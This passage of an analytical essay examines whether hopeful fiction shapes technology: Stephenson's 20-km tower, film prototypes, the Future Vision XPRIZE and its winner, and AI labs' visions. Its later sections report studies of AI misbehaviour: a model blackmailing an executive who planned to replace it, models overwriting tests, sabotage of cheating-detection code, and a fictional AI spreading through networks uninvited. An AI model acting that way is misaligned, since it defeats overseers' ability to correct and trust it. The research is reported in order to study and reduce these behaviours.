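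Stephenson also spends much of the essay on obstacles that no story could remove. He describes a meeting at which engineers come up with a promising idea, and someone with a laptop finds within seconds that it has been tried. If it failed, no manager will risk money on it, and if it succeeded, someone else owns the patent. Managers of public companies also fear shareholder lawsuits if a known risk goes wrong. Another of his examples is the shuttle's external fuel tank. Leaving the tanks in orbit would have roughly tripled the mass that the shuttle delivered there, and enthusiasts had detailed plans for turning them into space stations. Experts believed in the idea and most of the hardware existed, but NASA let the tank burn up after every launch, for reasons that Stephenson calls both technical and political.

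### The tall tower, from commission to print

Project Hieroglyph grew out of a criticism by Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, who also spoke at the conference and told the science fiction writers that they were the ones who had been "slacking off". Stephenson accepted the criticism. In MIT Technology Review's *Neal Stephenson on Science Fiction, Building Towers 20 Kilometers High and Insurance*, he described himself as a pessimist trying to become an optimist, and said that grim depictions of the future give people little incentive to build it.

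Arizona State University housed the project at its Center for Science and the Imagination. Ed Finn, the centre's director, and Kathryn Cramer, an experienced anthology editor, recruited the writers and paired them with scientists and engineers. The stories had to be based on technology that people could build now or very soon, given the money and what Arizona State University (2014) called "political will". Stephenson's rule of thumb was that a student graduating today should be able to start work on the technology and see it exist by retirement.

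For his own story, Stephenson chose an existing engineering idea. In 2003 Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist who also writes science fiction, and Vincent Denis had proposed a steel tower 20 kilometres high. The tallest building in the world, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, is 830 metres high. A rocket launched from the top of the tower would start above most of the atmosphere and could carry about twice the usual load. Stephenson telephoned Keith Hjelmstad, a professor of structural engineering at Arizona State, and asked whether anyone could build it.

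Hjelmstad explains his answer in Project Hieroglyph's *Structural Design of the Tall Tower*, starting with a plain column in still air. Every slice has to carry everything above it, so the lower slices need more steel, and that steel adds to the load on the slices below. The total weight of steel is W = P(e^µ − 1), where P is the load at the top and µ is the height times the steel's weight per unit of volume, divided by its strength. Hjelmstad estimates that holding up half a million tonnes, the weight of the Burj Khalifa, would take about 5 million tonnes of the best steel, which implies a µ of about 2.4. Halving the height would halve µ and reduce the steel needed to 1.2 million tonnes, while doubling it to 40 kilometres would increase the steel needed to about 60 million.

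The tower would also have to withstand the jet stream. Hjelmstad's design therefore has a base of about 25 square kilometres, narrows where the wind is strongest, and widens again at the top to make room for whatever people want to put there. It looks like the Eiffel Tower with a wide brim and needs around 250 million tonnes of steel, compared with five million for the column. That is about a sixth of the steel the world produced in 2012.

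Stephenson had imagined a "fractal" structure, in which each beam is a lattice of smaller beams, which are themselves lattices. Hjelmstad found that each added level of lattice increases the total wind load, so the main beams would need a smooth covering. He also considered shaping part of the tower to work like a sail. He could not say how to join the pieces, or how anyone would assemble the tower at minus 60 degrees in air too thin to breathe. Each horizontal brace at the bottom would be longer than any bridge span in the world.

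The published estimates vary widely. File 770, a science fiction news site, reported 430 million tons from a symposium in May 2013. Kelion, a BBC reporter, wrote that year of up to 985 million tonnes and a cost of as much as $1 trillion. The assumed wind speed alone can change such estimates greatly. Hjelmstad gives a peak of about 90 metres per second, or 324 kilometres an hour, while Kelion mentions jet-stream winds of more than 500. Wind force rises with the square of speed, so the faster wind would push about 2.4 times as hard. By then Stephenson and Hjelmstad had, in Stephenson's words, "hit the pause button" to re-examine the forces.

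The story, "Atmosphæra Incognita", went ahead without a solution. It appeared first in another collection in 2013 and then in the project's anthology, *Hieroglyph*, in September 2014. In it a billionaire decides to build the tower and pays for it, which avoids the problem of political will. Bruce Sterling, another novelist in the project, set his own contribution in the same structure, so the tower became a shared icon for two writers.

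### What followed the book

The project changed how at least one engineer thought. In Symmetry's *Sci-fi writers, scientists imagine the future*, Hjelmstad said he normally worked in a narrow world of codes, specifications and lawyers, and found it refreshing to leave. Working on the tower made him think about how to inspire his students, who were still emailing him ideas for it after the book was out. At Furman University in South Carolina, students in a sustainability course wrote hopeful stories. The Center for Science and the Imagination (2015) called the anthology award-winning and the culmination of three years' work. Arizona State University had announced it as the first of a series, but no second volume seems to have appeared under the Hieroglyph name.

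Nobody has started building the tower. Launches did become much cheaper, but with ordinary chemical rockets. Stephenson had complained in the essay that every country's space programme was repeating the rocketry of fifty years before, and wanted people to pursue the alternatives. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the first stage of a chemical rocket after an orbital launch, and within a few years it was reusing such stages routinely.

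The landing shows how hard it is to trace fiction's influence on engineering. The stage came down upright, as rockets do in the stories of the 1950s, which many people at SpaceX had read. But an upright landing also makes engineering sense, since the engines are already at the bottom and a rocket is strongest along its length, so a designer who had never read those stories might well have chosen it.

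### Working machines on the screen

The most careful case for the influence of fiction concerns film. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that does not yet exist but works perfectly in a film ("diegesis" is film scholars' word for the world inside the story). Inventors usually need money to build the working model that would attract funding. On screen, the machine only has to look as if it works, and the characters use it as though it were ordinary. The advisers who design these machines often hope to build real ones, and Kirby argues that such scenes persuade audiences that the technology is needed, would work and would do good.

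In the film *Threshold* (1981), a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart, and she walks out of the hospital in good health. Eleven doctors advised the film-makers, including Robert Jarvik, who modelled the film's heart on one he had already built and tested. In December 1982 surgeons at the University of Utah implanted a Jarvik heart in a dentist named Barney Clark. He lived for 112 days, attached by hoses to a large air compressor, and never went home. Kirby offers no measurement of whether the film made audiences readier to accept an artificial heart, and any who were persuaded had seen one that worked better than Clark's.

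Fiction's effect on funding is easier to trace than its effect on opinion. When the director Fritz Lang made *Woman in the Moon* (1929), he and his studio paid their adviser, the rocket theorist Hermann Oberth, to build a real rocket for the premiere. Oberth had less than four months to make one that could climb 90 kilometres. His attempts caused a series of explosions, one of which almost blinded him, and he fled Berlin. The launch he designed for the film was a great success, and space enthusiasts showed the scene for years afterwards to win supporters. But from 1932 the German army became the main funder of rocket research, and its engineers went on to build the V-2 missile, which killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp.

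With *Destination Moon* (1950), Heinlein tried to do for America what Oberth had done in Berlin. He calculated the flight by hand and persuaded the producers to cut singing cowboys, who would have made the trip seem like a joke, and a meteor shower, which would have made it seem dangerous. He also fought to keep a speech that made staying home seem dangerous, in which a general warns that whoever can launch missiles from the Moon will control the Earth. Kirby finds that reviewers echoed both the film's excitement about spaceflight and the general's warning.

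Eleven years later President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man in orbit. Stephenson's own essay quotes a NASA veteran who called the landings "communism's greatest achievement". Space films may have helped people imagine a landing, but they had not won over the public. Polls through most of the 1960s found that most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the money.

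Kirby's strongest case is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective played by Tom Cruise sorts data on a screen by moving his hands in the air. John Underkoffler, who had worked on such interfaces for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the system as if it were real. He drew its gestures from sign language, air traffic control and police hand signals, wrote a manual, and trained the actors. He also suggested a flaw, in which Cruise reaches out to shake someone's hand and his data slides into a corner of the screen. Investors and companies then asked him whether the machine existed and offered to pay for one. He founded a company, Oblong Industries, which won a contract with the arms maker Raytheon.

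In this case the film very probably did bring in the money, but it was a much less reliable guide to what people wanted. Gesture control was most successful in video games, where waving your arms is part of the fun. Few offices adopted it because holding up your arms all day is tiring, whereas an actor only has to do it for one scene.

Most of the evidence for these cases comes from the film-makers and inventors, who had reason to think that their films mattered. Kirby writes that he chose the cases that would best demonstrate his idea, so they cannot show how often it works. Polak's history has the same weakness. The paper does include some failures. *Mission to Mars* (2000) showed the engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for reaching Mars, which nobody has carried out. More than 65 companies and institutions helped with *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and there is still no passenger service to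 the Moon. In 2025 Kirby told Cal Poly Magazine that *Apollo 13* (1995) had greatly increased interest in NASA and in funding space travel. But NASA's budget was about the same in 2000 as in 1995, so it had shrunk after inflation.

### Inspiration and hindsight

Popular accounts of fiction inspiring engineers usually mention the mobile phone. Martin Cooper of Motorola made the first public call from a handheld mobile phone in 1973, and the story goes that he took the idea from Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek*, which began in 1966. Cooper has at times gone along with this, but he has also said he was thinking of the wrist radio that the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy wore twenty years before *Star Trek*. The phone also had origins that didn't depend on *Star Trek*. Engineers at Bell Laboratories had described a cellular telephone network in 1947, and Motorola already made portable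 radios. Motorola was also in a hurry to show American regulators that they shouldn't give the new frequencies to its much larger rival AT&T.

The influence of fiction on the physicist Leo Szilard is better documented. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, a war fought with them, and the world government that follows. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in March 1934 he sent pages of the novel with a letter to an industrialist he hoped to interest. The letter shows that he had the book in mind before anyone knew whether his idea would work. He later recalled that the novel had not made him wonder whether such things could happen, but that he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction might mean.

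| Invention and fiction | What came before the fiction | What the fiction seems to have added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart, *Threshold* | A heart tested in animals | Publicity | The film and its list of advisers |
| Liquid-fuel rocket, *Woman in the Moon* | Oberth's theory | Research money and a clip for fundraising | Memoirs, studio documents, press reports |
| Gesture control, *Minority Report* | Underkoffler's doctoral work | Investors and a company | Mostly his own account |
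| Mobile phone, *Star Trek* | Cellular plans, portable radios | Perhaps nothing | Recollections that conflict |
| Chain reaction, *The World Set Free* | Recent discoveries in physics | Caution about publishing | A letter from the time, later recollections |

In the film cases, inventors used the story to promote work they had already begun. The films did have an influence, but it was closer to advertising than to Stephenson's theory, in which the writer's vision of the future gives engineers their goal.

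To show that a story influenced an invention, a historian would want a notebook, letter or funding proposal that mentions the story and dates from before the invention succeeded, when there was less reason to make up an inspiring origin. Evidence that the inventor changed course after reading the story would also help. So would details shared by the story and the invention that engineering did not require. Two designers might independently choose a round wheel, but if both put the same odd ornament on the hub, one has probably seen the other's work.

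None of this would show how often fiction matters, because that requires counting the failures too. A researcher could list every new device in the science fiction magazines of 1950, match each with an equally plausible proposal from that year's engineering journals that no fiction writer had used, and count how many in each group had been built by 2000. If the count were 15 out of 100 in each group, the stories probably made no difference. The matching would be the hard part, because writers choose ideas that already excite engineers.

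### Grim stories inspire people too

Stephenson's own list of icons weakens his claim that gloomy fiction is to blame for a shortage of builders. Gibson's cyberspace excited a generation of programmers, though it comes from *Neuromancer* (1984), a novel about addicts, criminals and ruthless corporations. *Minority Report* is a warning about a police force that arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. Underkoffler told Kirby he was disturbed that iris scanners and other surveillance devices from the film were arriving ahead of schedule.

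Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) is the clearest example. Its hero lives in a storage unit in a broken-up America and escapes into a virtual world called the Metaverse. Kelion reports that J Allard, a former Microsoft executive, used to insist that everyone developing the Xbox games console read it. Facebook renamed itself Meta after the Metaverse in 2021, and its virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $50 billion between 2021 and 2024. This supports the theory that a fictional icon can set thousands of engineers to work on one thing, but the icon was a poor guide to what the public wanted, and the novel's bleak view of the society around the Metaverse did not deter them.

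Readers can adopt the technology in a story and ignore its moral. For example, the writer of a hopeful story about AI may care most about the fair institutions around the machine, but engineers who admire the story may build only the machine.

### Whether AI has a hieroglyph

AI products fit Stephenson's theory well. Robots were on his original list, and the friendly talking computer is almost as familiar. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his computer's voice. Near the end of the film, he learns that she is in love with 641 other people, and she then leaves him. The post is evidence from the time, but it proves only that Altman had the film in mind at the launch.

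A society that governs AI well is much harder to turn into an icon than a tall tower. One drawing conveys what the tower is for, and Hjelmstad could test the design with an equation and find that the wind was the problem. A liability law can't be drawn, or tested with an equation to find where it will fail. An icon works in Stephenson's sense only if everyone agrees on its meaning, and people disagree about what such a society should be like. One viewer, for example, found the Foresight Institute's film about an AI auditor lonely. Even if everyone agreed on an icon, rival companies would have the same commercial reasons to sell riskier AI.

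However, small parts of a good society can have a visible form. In 1856 the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia adopted a ballot that the government printed and the voter marked alone in a booth. Anyone could see how it worked, and Britain adopted the method in 1872, followed by most American states around 1890. It spread from a working example rather than a novel, but a writer might do something similar for AI by describing one procedure closely, such as what an inspector does on arriving at a data centre and what happens if the manager won't open the door, without anyone needing to picture the whole society.

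### Why novelists write about empires

In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Beatrice Erkers of the Existential Hope program asked the novelists Ken Liu and Ada Palmer why imagined futures so often turn to empire and catastrophe. Palmer, who is also a historian of Renaissance Europe, replied that empire is easy to write about because a few characters hold all the power and their quarrels decide everything. She said a republic with dozens of overlapping offices and moderately prosperous officials is far harder to make exciting, and invited doubters to try writing a novel about the European Union.

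Stephenson thought that writers had turned gloomy because they took technology for granted and noticed only its side effects. If that were the only cause, a challenge like Crow's might be enough to change their outlook. Palmer's explanation concerns the form of fiction itself, which would mean that asking for optimism is not enough. Stephenson's Hieroglyph story about a tower supports her, because he set out to be hopeful and still gave the decision to build it to one very rich man. Palmer's own *Terra Ignota* novels imagine a plural 25th century in which people choose which nation to belong to, but much of the plot depends on a handful of leaders who know one another intimately, and it ends in a world war.

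Liu thinks people also use grand history to justify themselves. He compares today's technology executives with the medieval Venetians who stole the body of St Mark from Alexandria to prove that theirs was a great Christian city. Someone who claims to be an agent of historical forces can dismiss complaints by saying the change was coming anyway. Palmer objects to this "Great Forces" history because, like the older kind about great men, it leaves everyone else with no choice. Both are therefore suspicious of describing the future as inevitable, which is common in talk about AI, including some of the hopeful talk.

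Liu prefers to look at how work has already changed. Forty years ago, he says, customer service workers were respected professionals. Companies gradually reduced the job to reading from a script, which made it easy to replace the workers with a language model. On this account, the loss of dignity that people now resent came from the scripts, not the model. A hopeful story that showed only better machines would miss this problem. Erkers was surprised by how much of the conversation was about work.

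Palmer also offered a case that bears on the steering claim. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch, who lived through the Black Death, thought people would find it easier to end war than plague. He could picture political change but not an end to disease. Medicine has since conquered many diseases, while wars continue. But Petrarch was only one man, and others pictured medicine's victories long before they happened. The Marquis de Condorcet, writing in the 1790s, expected infectious disease to disappear, though Europeans had been picturing peace for just as long.

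## The Future Vision XPRIZE and films paid for by technology companies

Neal Stephenson promoted hopeful science fiction again in 2026, as a judge of the Future Vision XPRIZE, a film competition with more than $3.5 million in prizes. Project Hieroglyph had tried to reach engineers. Peter Diamandis, the competition's founder, also hoped to inspire future engineers, but he wanted to make the general public less afraid of AI as well. Much of his backing came from companies and investors that make money from AI.

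### Diamandis's two aims

Diamandis, a Harvard-trained doctor and entrepreneur, set up the XPRIZE Foundation in the 1990s to offer large prizes for technical feats, beginning with private spaceflight. He told Observer that watching *Star Trek* as a child in the 1960s inspired him to start companies in health, space and education, and that Hollywood now shows only bleak futures, such as those in *Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror*. If such films are people's only image of the future, "why would you want to live there?" he asked in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

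He hopes the winning film will be a *Star Trek* for today's young people. He also told Observer that fear of AI is growing and will lead to serious social unrest, and he planned to "flood" YouTube with the entries to counter that fear. If the films inspire young people, it should show in what they go on to study and build. Success at calming the public would only mean that people worry less, whether or not they have good reason to worry. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the payments company Block had just laid off 4,000 people, with its chief executive citing AI tools. A hopeful film might make those workers feel better about AI without improving their job prospects.

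### The rules and the money

The competition opened on 9 March and closed on 15 August. XPRIZE's launch statement, *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, invited anyone in the world to submit a three-minute trailer or short film and a treatment (a prose outline of the full film) of up to twelve pages. Entries had to show "compelling, hopeful visions" of a future that technology makes possible. Entrants could use live action, animation or AI, but Diamandis barred AI from writing the scripts because he wanted the films to have "human spirit and purpose". Nobody can reliably tell from three minutes of dialogue whether a person wrote it, so this rule depended largely on the entrants' honesty.

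| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grand prize, towards making the feature film | $2.5 million |
| Grand prize, in cash for the screenplay | $100,000 |
| Four runners-up | $100,000 each |
| Ten further awards to finalists | $10,000 each |
| Public vote, shared by five films | $100,000 in total |

About four-fifths of this money goes to a single film. Before the ceremony Moonshots, the events company that staged it, called the $2.5 million a grant, but Mega (2026) reported in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that it was an equity investment. A film-maker who receives a grant keeps whatever the film earns, whereas an equity investor takes a share of the profits. Republic Film, an investment platform, also plans to raise at least $1 million more from the public, who would share in any profits. The film therefore has to make money as well as inspire people, and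 Ada Palmer's point about republics and empires suggests that the futures that sell best may not be the best ones to live in.

The foundation's earlier prizes were easier to judge. In 2004 SpaceShipOne won the first, worth $10 million, by flying above 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, which anyone with the tracking data could confirm. Hopefulness can't be measured that way, so the result of the Future Vision prize depended on who the judges were.

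### The backers and their critics

Google joined as the "creative technology partner", together with Range Media Partners, a talent management company with which it runs a film initiative called 100 Zeros. In its call for entries, Google recommended its own AI video tool, Flow. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, was the presenting sponsor, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, backed the prize personally. Other supporters included:

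- Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest buys shares in technology companies
- Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also spends heavily on politics to influence AI law
- Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency
- Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- the actor Seth Green
- Rod Roddenberry, son of the creator of *Star Trek*

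Nearly all the investors and companies on the list would gain if the public worried less about AI. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Technologie und Zukunft* centred its criticism on this. It cited older promises, such as Google's to make the world's knowledge accessible and Meta's to connect humanity, and argued that they fade once billions are at stake. It added that Europeans who live with the division and hatred on social networks have limited trust that these backers will use the technology well. It also quoted Wood's hope that the competition might produce a blueprint for technologies worth trillions of dollars.

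Kelley and Inteligencia defend the prize in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a blog post that Kelley tidied with an AI tool. They argue that cautionary tales help people avoid danger, but that builders also need something to aim for. They think a person who watches fifty short visions of progress is rehearsing what "good" might look like. They also note that AI has made professional-looking trailers cheap enough for small teams, whose ideas would once have circulated as scripts that people "politely ignored". This last point is the strongest, because more than 2,500 people or teams entered. That is a large number for a contest that required a finished film, though well short of the 5,000 or even 10,000 that Diamandis had thought possible.

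Criticism of the backers' motives can't show that any particular film is propaganda, so it is better to look at who chose the films and what they chose. Kelley and Inteligencia report that Range, XPRIZE and Google picked fifty of the entries and that five of those reached the stage. The screeners therefore rejected 98 percent of the 2,500 three-minute films before the public vote began, and the famous judges saw only what was left.

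The screening also drew complaints about the judging and the content of some videos. XPRIZE acknowledged these concerns, and said that a partner was managing the review and that XPRIZE had not yet been directly involved in judging. It removed videos it considered inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final phases.

### The Gifted

The winner, announced in Los Angeles on 25 September, was *The Gifted*, by an independent film-maker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. In August, XPRIZE (2026) had named four judges: Stephenson, Roddenberry, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Mira Lane, a Google vice president. Mega also lists John Zissimos of Salesforce on the final panel, so two of the five judges worked for companies paying for the competition.

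In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her text messages, recorded voice and diary. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, the resulting AI emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for everybody there. An Albanian news report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, adds that it never gives orders and only asks. The film-maker, who directed, edited and scored the trailer alone, believes the greatest promise of technology lies in empathy and human connection.

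People understandably find this attractive, since the AI in *The Gifted* forces nobody to do anything and gives a town the kind of attention that most people would like more of. It also relieves loneliness, whereas one viewer found the Foresight Institute's film about an AI auditor lonely.

Other viewers might not want to live in that town. The mother seems to have had no say in her return, and the boy rebuilds her partly from a diary, which people usually write for themselves. The effect on him is also uncertain. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined a dying woman who leaves a chatbot of herself for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, but as it adapts to his needs, it begins to suggest that the two will soon meet in person. The paper recommends keeping such products away from children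 and asking for consent from both the people whose data they contain and the people who will use them.

*Black Mirror*, one of the series Diamandis blames for the gloom, used almost the same idea in a 2013 episode, "Be Right Back". A woman recreates her dead partner from his messages and posts, and later from his voice. She can neither love the copy nor throw it away, and keeps it in the attic. The two stories differ mainly in how well the copy works. A film-maker can decide that it works well, but in reality somebody would have to find out, perhaps by testing it on a grieving child.

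In *The Gifted*, an AI leaves its maker's computer and spreads through a town's networks without permission. This is a standard opening for a disaster film, but *The Gifted* is hopeful because the AI turns out to be kind. Vitalik Buterin objected to the Culture novels because their humans live as the pets of benevolent machines, and he could make a similar objection here. The AI asks before it acts, but a town that comes to depend on it may find it hard to refuse.

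### Whether a jury can judge hope

The public seems to have agreed with the jury. *The Gifted* also won the audience award, which was sponsored by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and came with another $50,000. Voters saw two of the fifty films side by side and answered "Which future do you prefer?", which is easier than ranking all fifty.

This is decent evidence that the judges' taste was not eccentric, but weaker evidence that people want the future in the film. The voters had gone to the competition's website, and many were probably entrants, their friends or fans of the genre. Viewers may also choose the more gripping of two trailers, whatever question they are asked. The organisers could have asked each viewer separately whether they liked the film and whether they would move to the town and let the system into their home, since some people would surely say yes only to the first.

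A film can also feel hopeful without describing anything a person could do. In *The Gifted*, one gifted child changes a whole town, much as one billionaire decides to build Stephenson's tower. Viewers may leave wanting to be kinder, which is worth something, but the film doesn't show how a town could decide whether to accept such a system or how it could switch the system off.

The fifty finalists offered other ideas of a good future. Kelley and Inteligencia's favourite, *Provenance*, takes place in 2160, when people inherit their ancestors' memories through crafts such as pottery. Another of their choices concerns two teenagers who meet inside on-demand dreams. Neither story depends on an AI that looks after everybody. If either had won the $2.5 million, the prize would have promoted quite a different future under the same brief.

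### AI on Screen

Google and Range had already begun a programme with a more open brief. AI on Screen, an eighteen-month programme launched in 2025, commissions short films about the relationship between people and AI. Google was also tired of nightmarish portrayals of AI, but it did not require film-makers to show a good future. In *Sweetwater*, one of the first two films, Michael Keaton directs and stars as a man who visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity. In the other, *Lucid*, a couple try to escape their stifling life with a device that lets them share a dream.

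The first two commissions included a mother who returns as a machine, as did *The Gifted* a year later. But Keaton was free to leave viewers unsure whether the hologram is a comfort or a trap, whereas an XPRIZE entrant who did the same risked failing to meet the brief. The stricter rule produces more cheerful films, but viewers who know that only hopeful films could win learn little from them about what the film-maker expects.

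### Films that audiences may not want

The finished feature can affect the public only if people watch it. TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* praised the trailer for *The Gifted* as a possibly stunning technical achievement, but its reviewer did not want to see the film. The reviewer found the dialogue weak and thought a face on the poster looked almost, but not quite, like the actor Amy Adams. The article also reported an analysis of Google searches by Filmustage, which makes software for planning film productions. In one month, searches for "movies with no AI" rose by 345 percent and searches for "movies made with AI" by 112 percent. TechRadar warned against reading much into the size of these increases, since searches for a rare phrase can triple from a tiny base. If many viewers do dislike AI-made films, using one to improve their opinion of AI may worsen it.

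People are also using AI tools to make dark films. ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech je sci-fi* describes *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a horror film set on a planet where human bodies and minds are for sale. People wrote the script and voiced the characters, but AI generated all the images. The film has an American release date of 4 December 2026, and its trailer has had more than 2.5 million views. The director, Zack London, was already known online for his short films. His fans include Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's business partner, so people who profit from technology evidently enjoy grim stories about it too.

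### How a model might learn to be a villain

In his podcast episode for Existential Hope, Diamandis argues that AI acts like a villain because of how people trained it. That argument doesn't depend on anyone watching the films.

The idea depends on how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of books, websites and other text. To predict stories well, it has to learn how each kind of character tends to behave, for example that detectives ask questions and that computers usually fight back when they discover a plan to switch them off. Then, in post-training, the developer teaches the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. Developers cannot cover every situation, and in those they leave out, the model may fall back on what it learned about AI characters in general. If 90 of every 100 stories about shutting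 down an AI have it resist, resistance is the most likely continuation, even if nothing in the model resembles a wish to survive.

This requires a model to pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in *Taken out of context* that models can do this. They trained models on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. When prompted to reply as Pangolin, the models often answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This worked only when the training text contained many rewordings of the same fact, so a single film may not be enough to change a model's behaviour.

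In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called the danger "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment means an AI acting against the aims of the people it is supposed to serve. Turner worried about science fiction, and also about other safety researchers' detailed accounts of how an AI might deceive its makers, which end up in the training text too.

### Experiments that changed the training text

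Researchers have tested this by adding or removing such text and comparing the resulting models. In early 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by altering a test in order to pass it. They generated one set of documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent reward hacker and another that described it as never reward hacking. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in programming tasks. Further training like that used for Anthropic's products removed the most severe effects, but some subtler ones remained.

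The most direct experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained several models from scratch, varying what the models read about AI. They then gave the models situations in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a misaligned one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), which is small by current standards.

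| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI filtered out | about 31% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about misaligned AI | about 51% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Adding bad examples made little difference, perhaps because the ordinary text already had plenty. Removing the discussion of AI helped somewhat, but adding good examples helped far more. Post-training weakened these differences without erasing them. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could use the method without restarting training.

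These models were choosing between written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment closer to real work, in which a model managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, and models from other companies did so at similarly high rates. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival.

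In one experiment, the company trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about an AI that behaves admirably. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail or email, yet the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Another experiment suggests that such stories work better when they explain the AI's reasons. Training on examples in which the model refused to misbehave reduced misaligned responses from 22 to 15 percent, and examples that also explained the model's reasons reduced them to 3 percent.

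Anthropic combined the stories with the principles, so the effect of the stories alone is unknown. The company was also testing its own products. The scenario it used had become famous, and a model may behave better in a test it recognises than it does elsewhere.

Stories also can't be the only source of bad behaviour, and hopeful fiction would not fix a training process that rewards dishonesty. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks because its training process rewarded cheating. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 percent of trials it tried to sabotage code intended to detect such cheating.

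### Stories written for machines

These experiments support Diamandis's claim that descriptions of AI influence how AI behaves, but they give much less support to a film prize as a way of improving those descriptions. If all 2,500 entrants wrote the full twelve pages at 500 words a page, and every treatment ended up in a model's training text, that would add 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the treatments would supply one token in every 750,000. The trailers themselves contain far fewer words. A successful feature film would add more text, because reviewers and fans would write about it for years, but in the meantime a model's developer can generate millions of suitable stories by machine, and those stories don't have to be entertaining.

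Under this argument, novelists can still write dark stories about AI, which help people think about what could go wrong. Developers can leave *The Terminator* out of a model's training data without taking it away from people. However, a model trained on no text about deceptive AI may be less useful to researchers who want its help in catching one. The 2026 results suggest that adding good examples would achieve more than filtering.

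Good examples are harder to choose for training a model than for showing to a cinema audience. A person can enjoy *The Gifted* as a fable about love and know that real software should not move into a town's networks uninvited. A model trained on ten thousand variations of the plot might learn that a caring AI may spread wherever it finds someone to help, behaviour that safety researchers particularly want to prevent. A developer who wanted to use the story would probably rewrite it so that the mother stays on the boy's computer until the town has voted on whether to let her out.

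## Hopeful visions published by AI laboratories

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own visions of good futures with AI, while Google has paid other people to imagine them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, and OpenAI's Sam Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. In September 2026, a platform started by Google researchers published *Principles for a New Utopianism* by the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave. Amodei and Altman sell the technology whose benefits they describe, so readers have to take that interest into account when judging their visions.

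### Why Amodei had kept quiet about the benefits

People often take Amodei for a "doomer" because he and his company talk so much about the dangers of AI. He gives four reasons for having said little about the benefits. He thought market forces would deliver most of them anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do. He also thought that AI companies sound like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits, and that too much "talking your book", or promoting what you have a stake in, is bad for the soul. He disliked the grandiosity of leaders who write like prophets bringing their people to salvation. And he wanted to avoid the trappings of science fiction, which he thinks make the claims seem unreal to anyone outside a small subculture.

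His first reason is a serious argument against existential hope in general. If the market will bring the good things anyway, picturing them is wasted effort. Amodei replies that fear alone is "not enough" and that people also need something to fight for, a gain large enough to make them drop their quarrels. This resembles the modest reading of Polak, in which a shared picture helps people work together. His essay also supports a better reply. He doesn't trust the market to bring new medicines to poor countries or to protect democracy, so in those areas it could matter a great deal whether people want the good outcome enough to work for it.

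### How a century of biology might fit into ten years

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work through a computer as a remote employee does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

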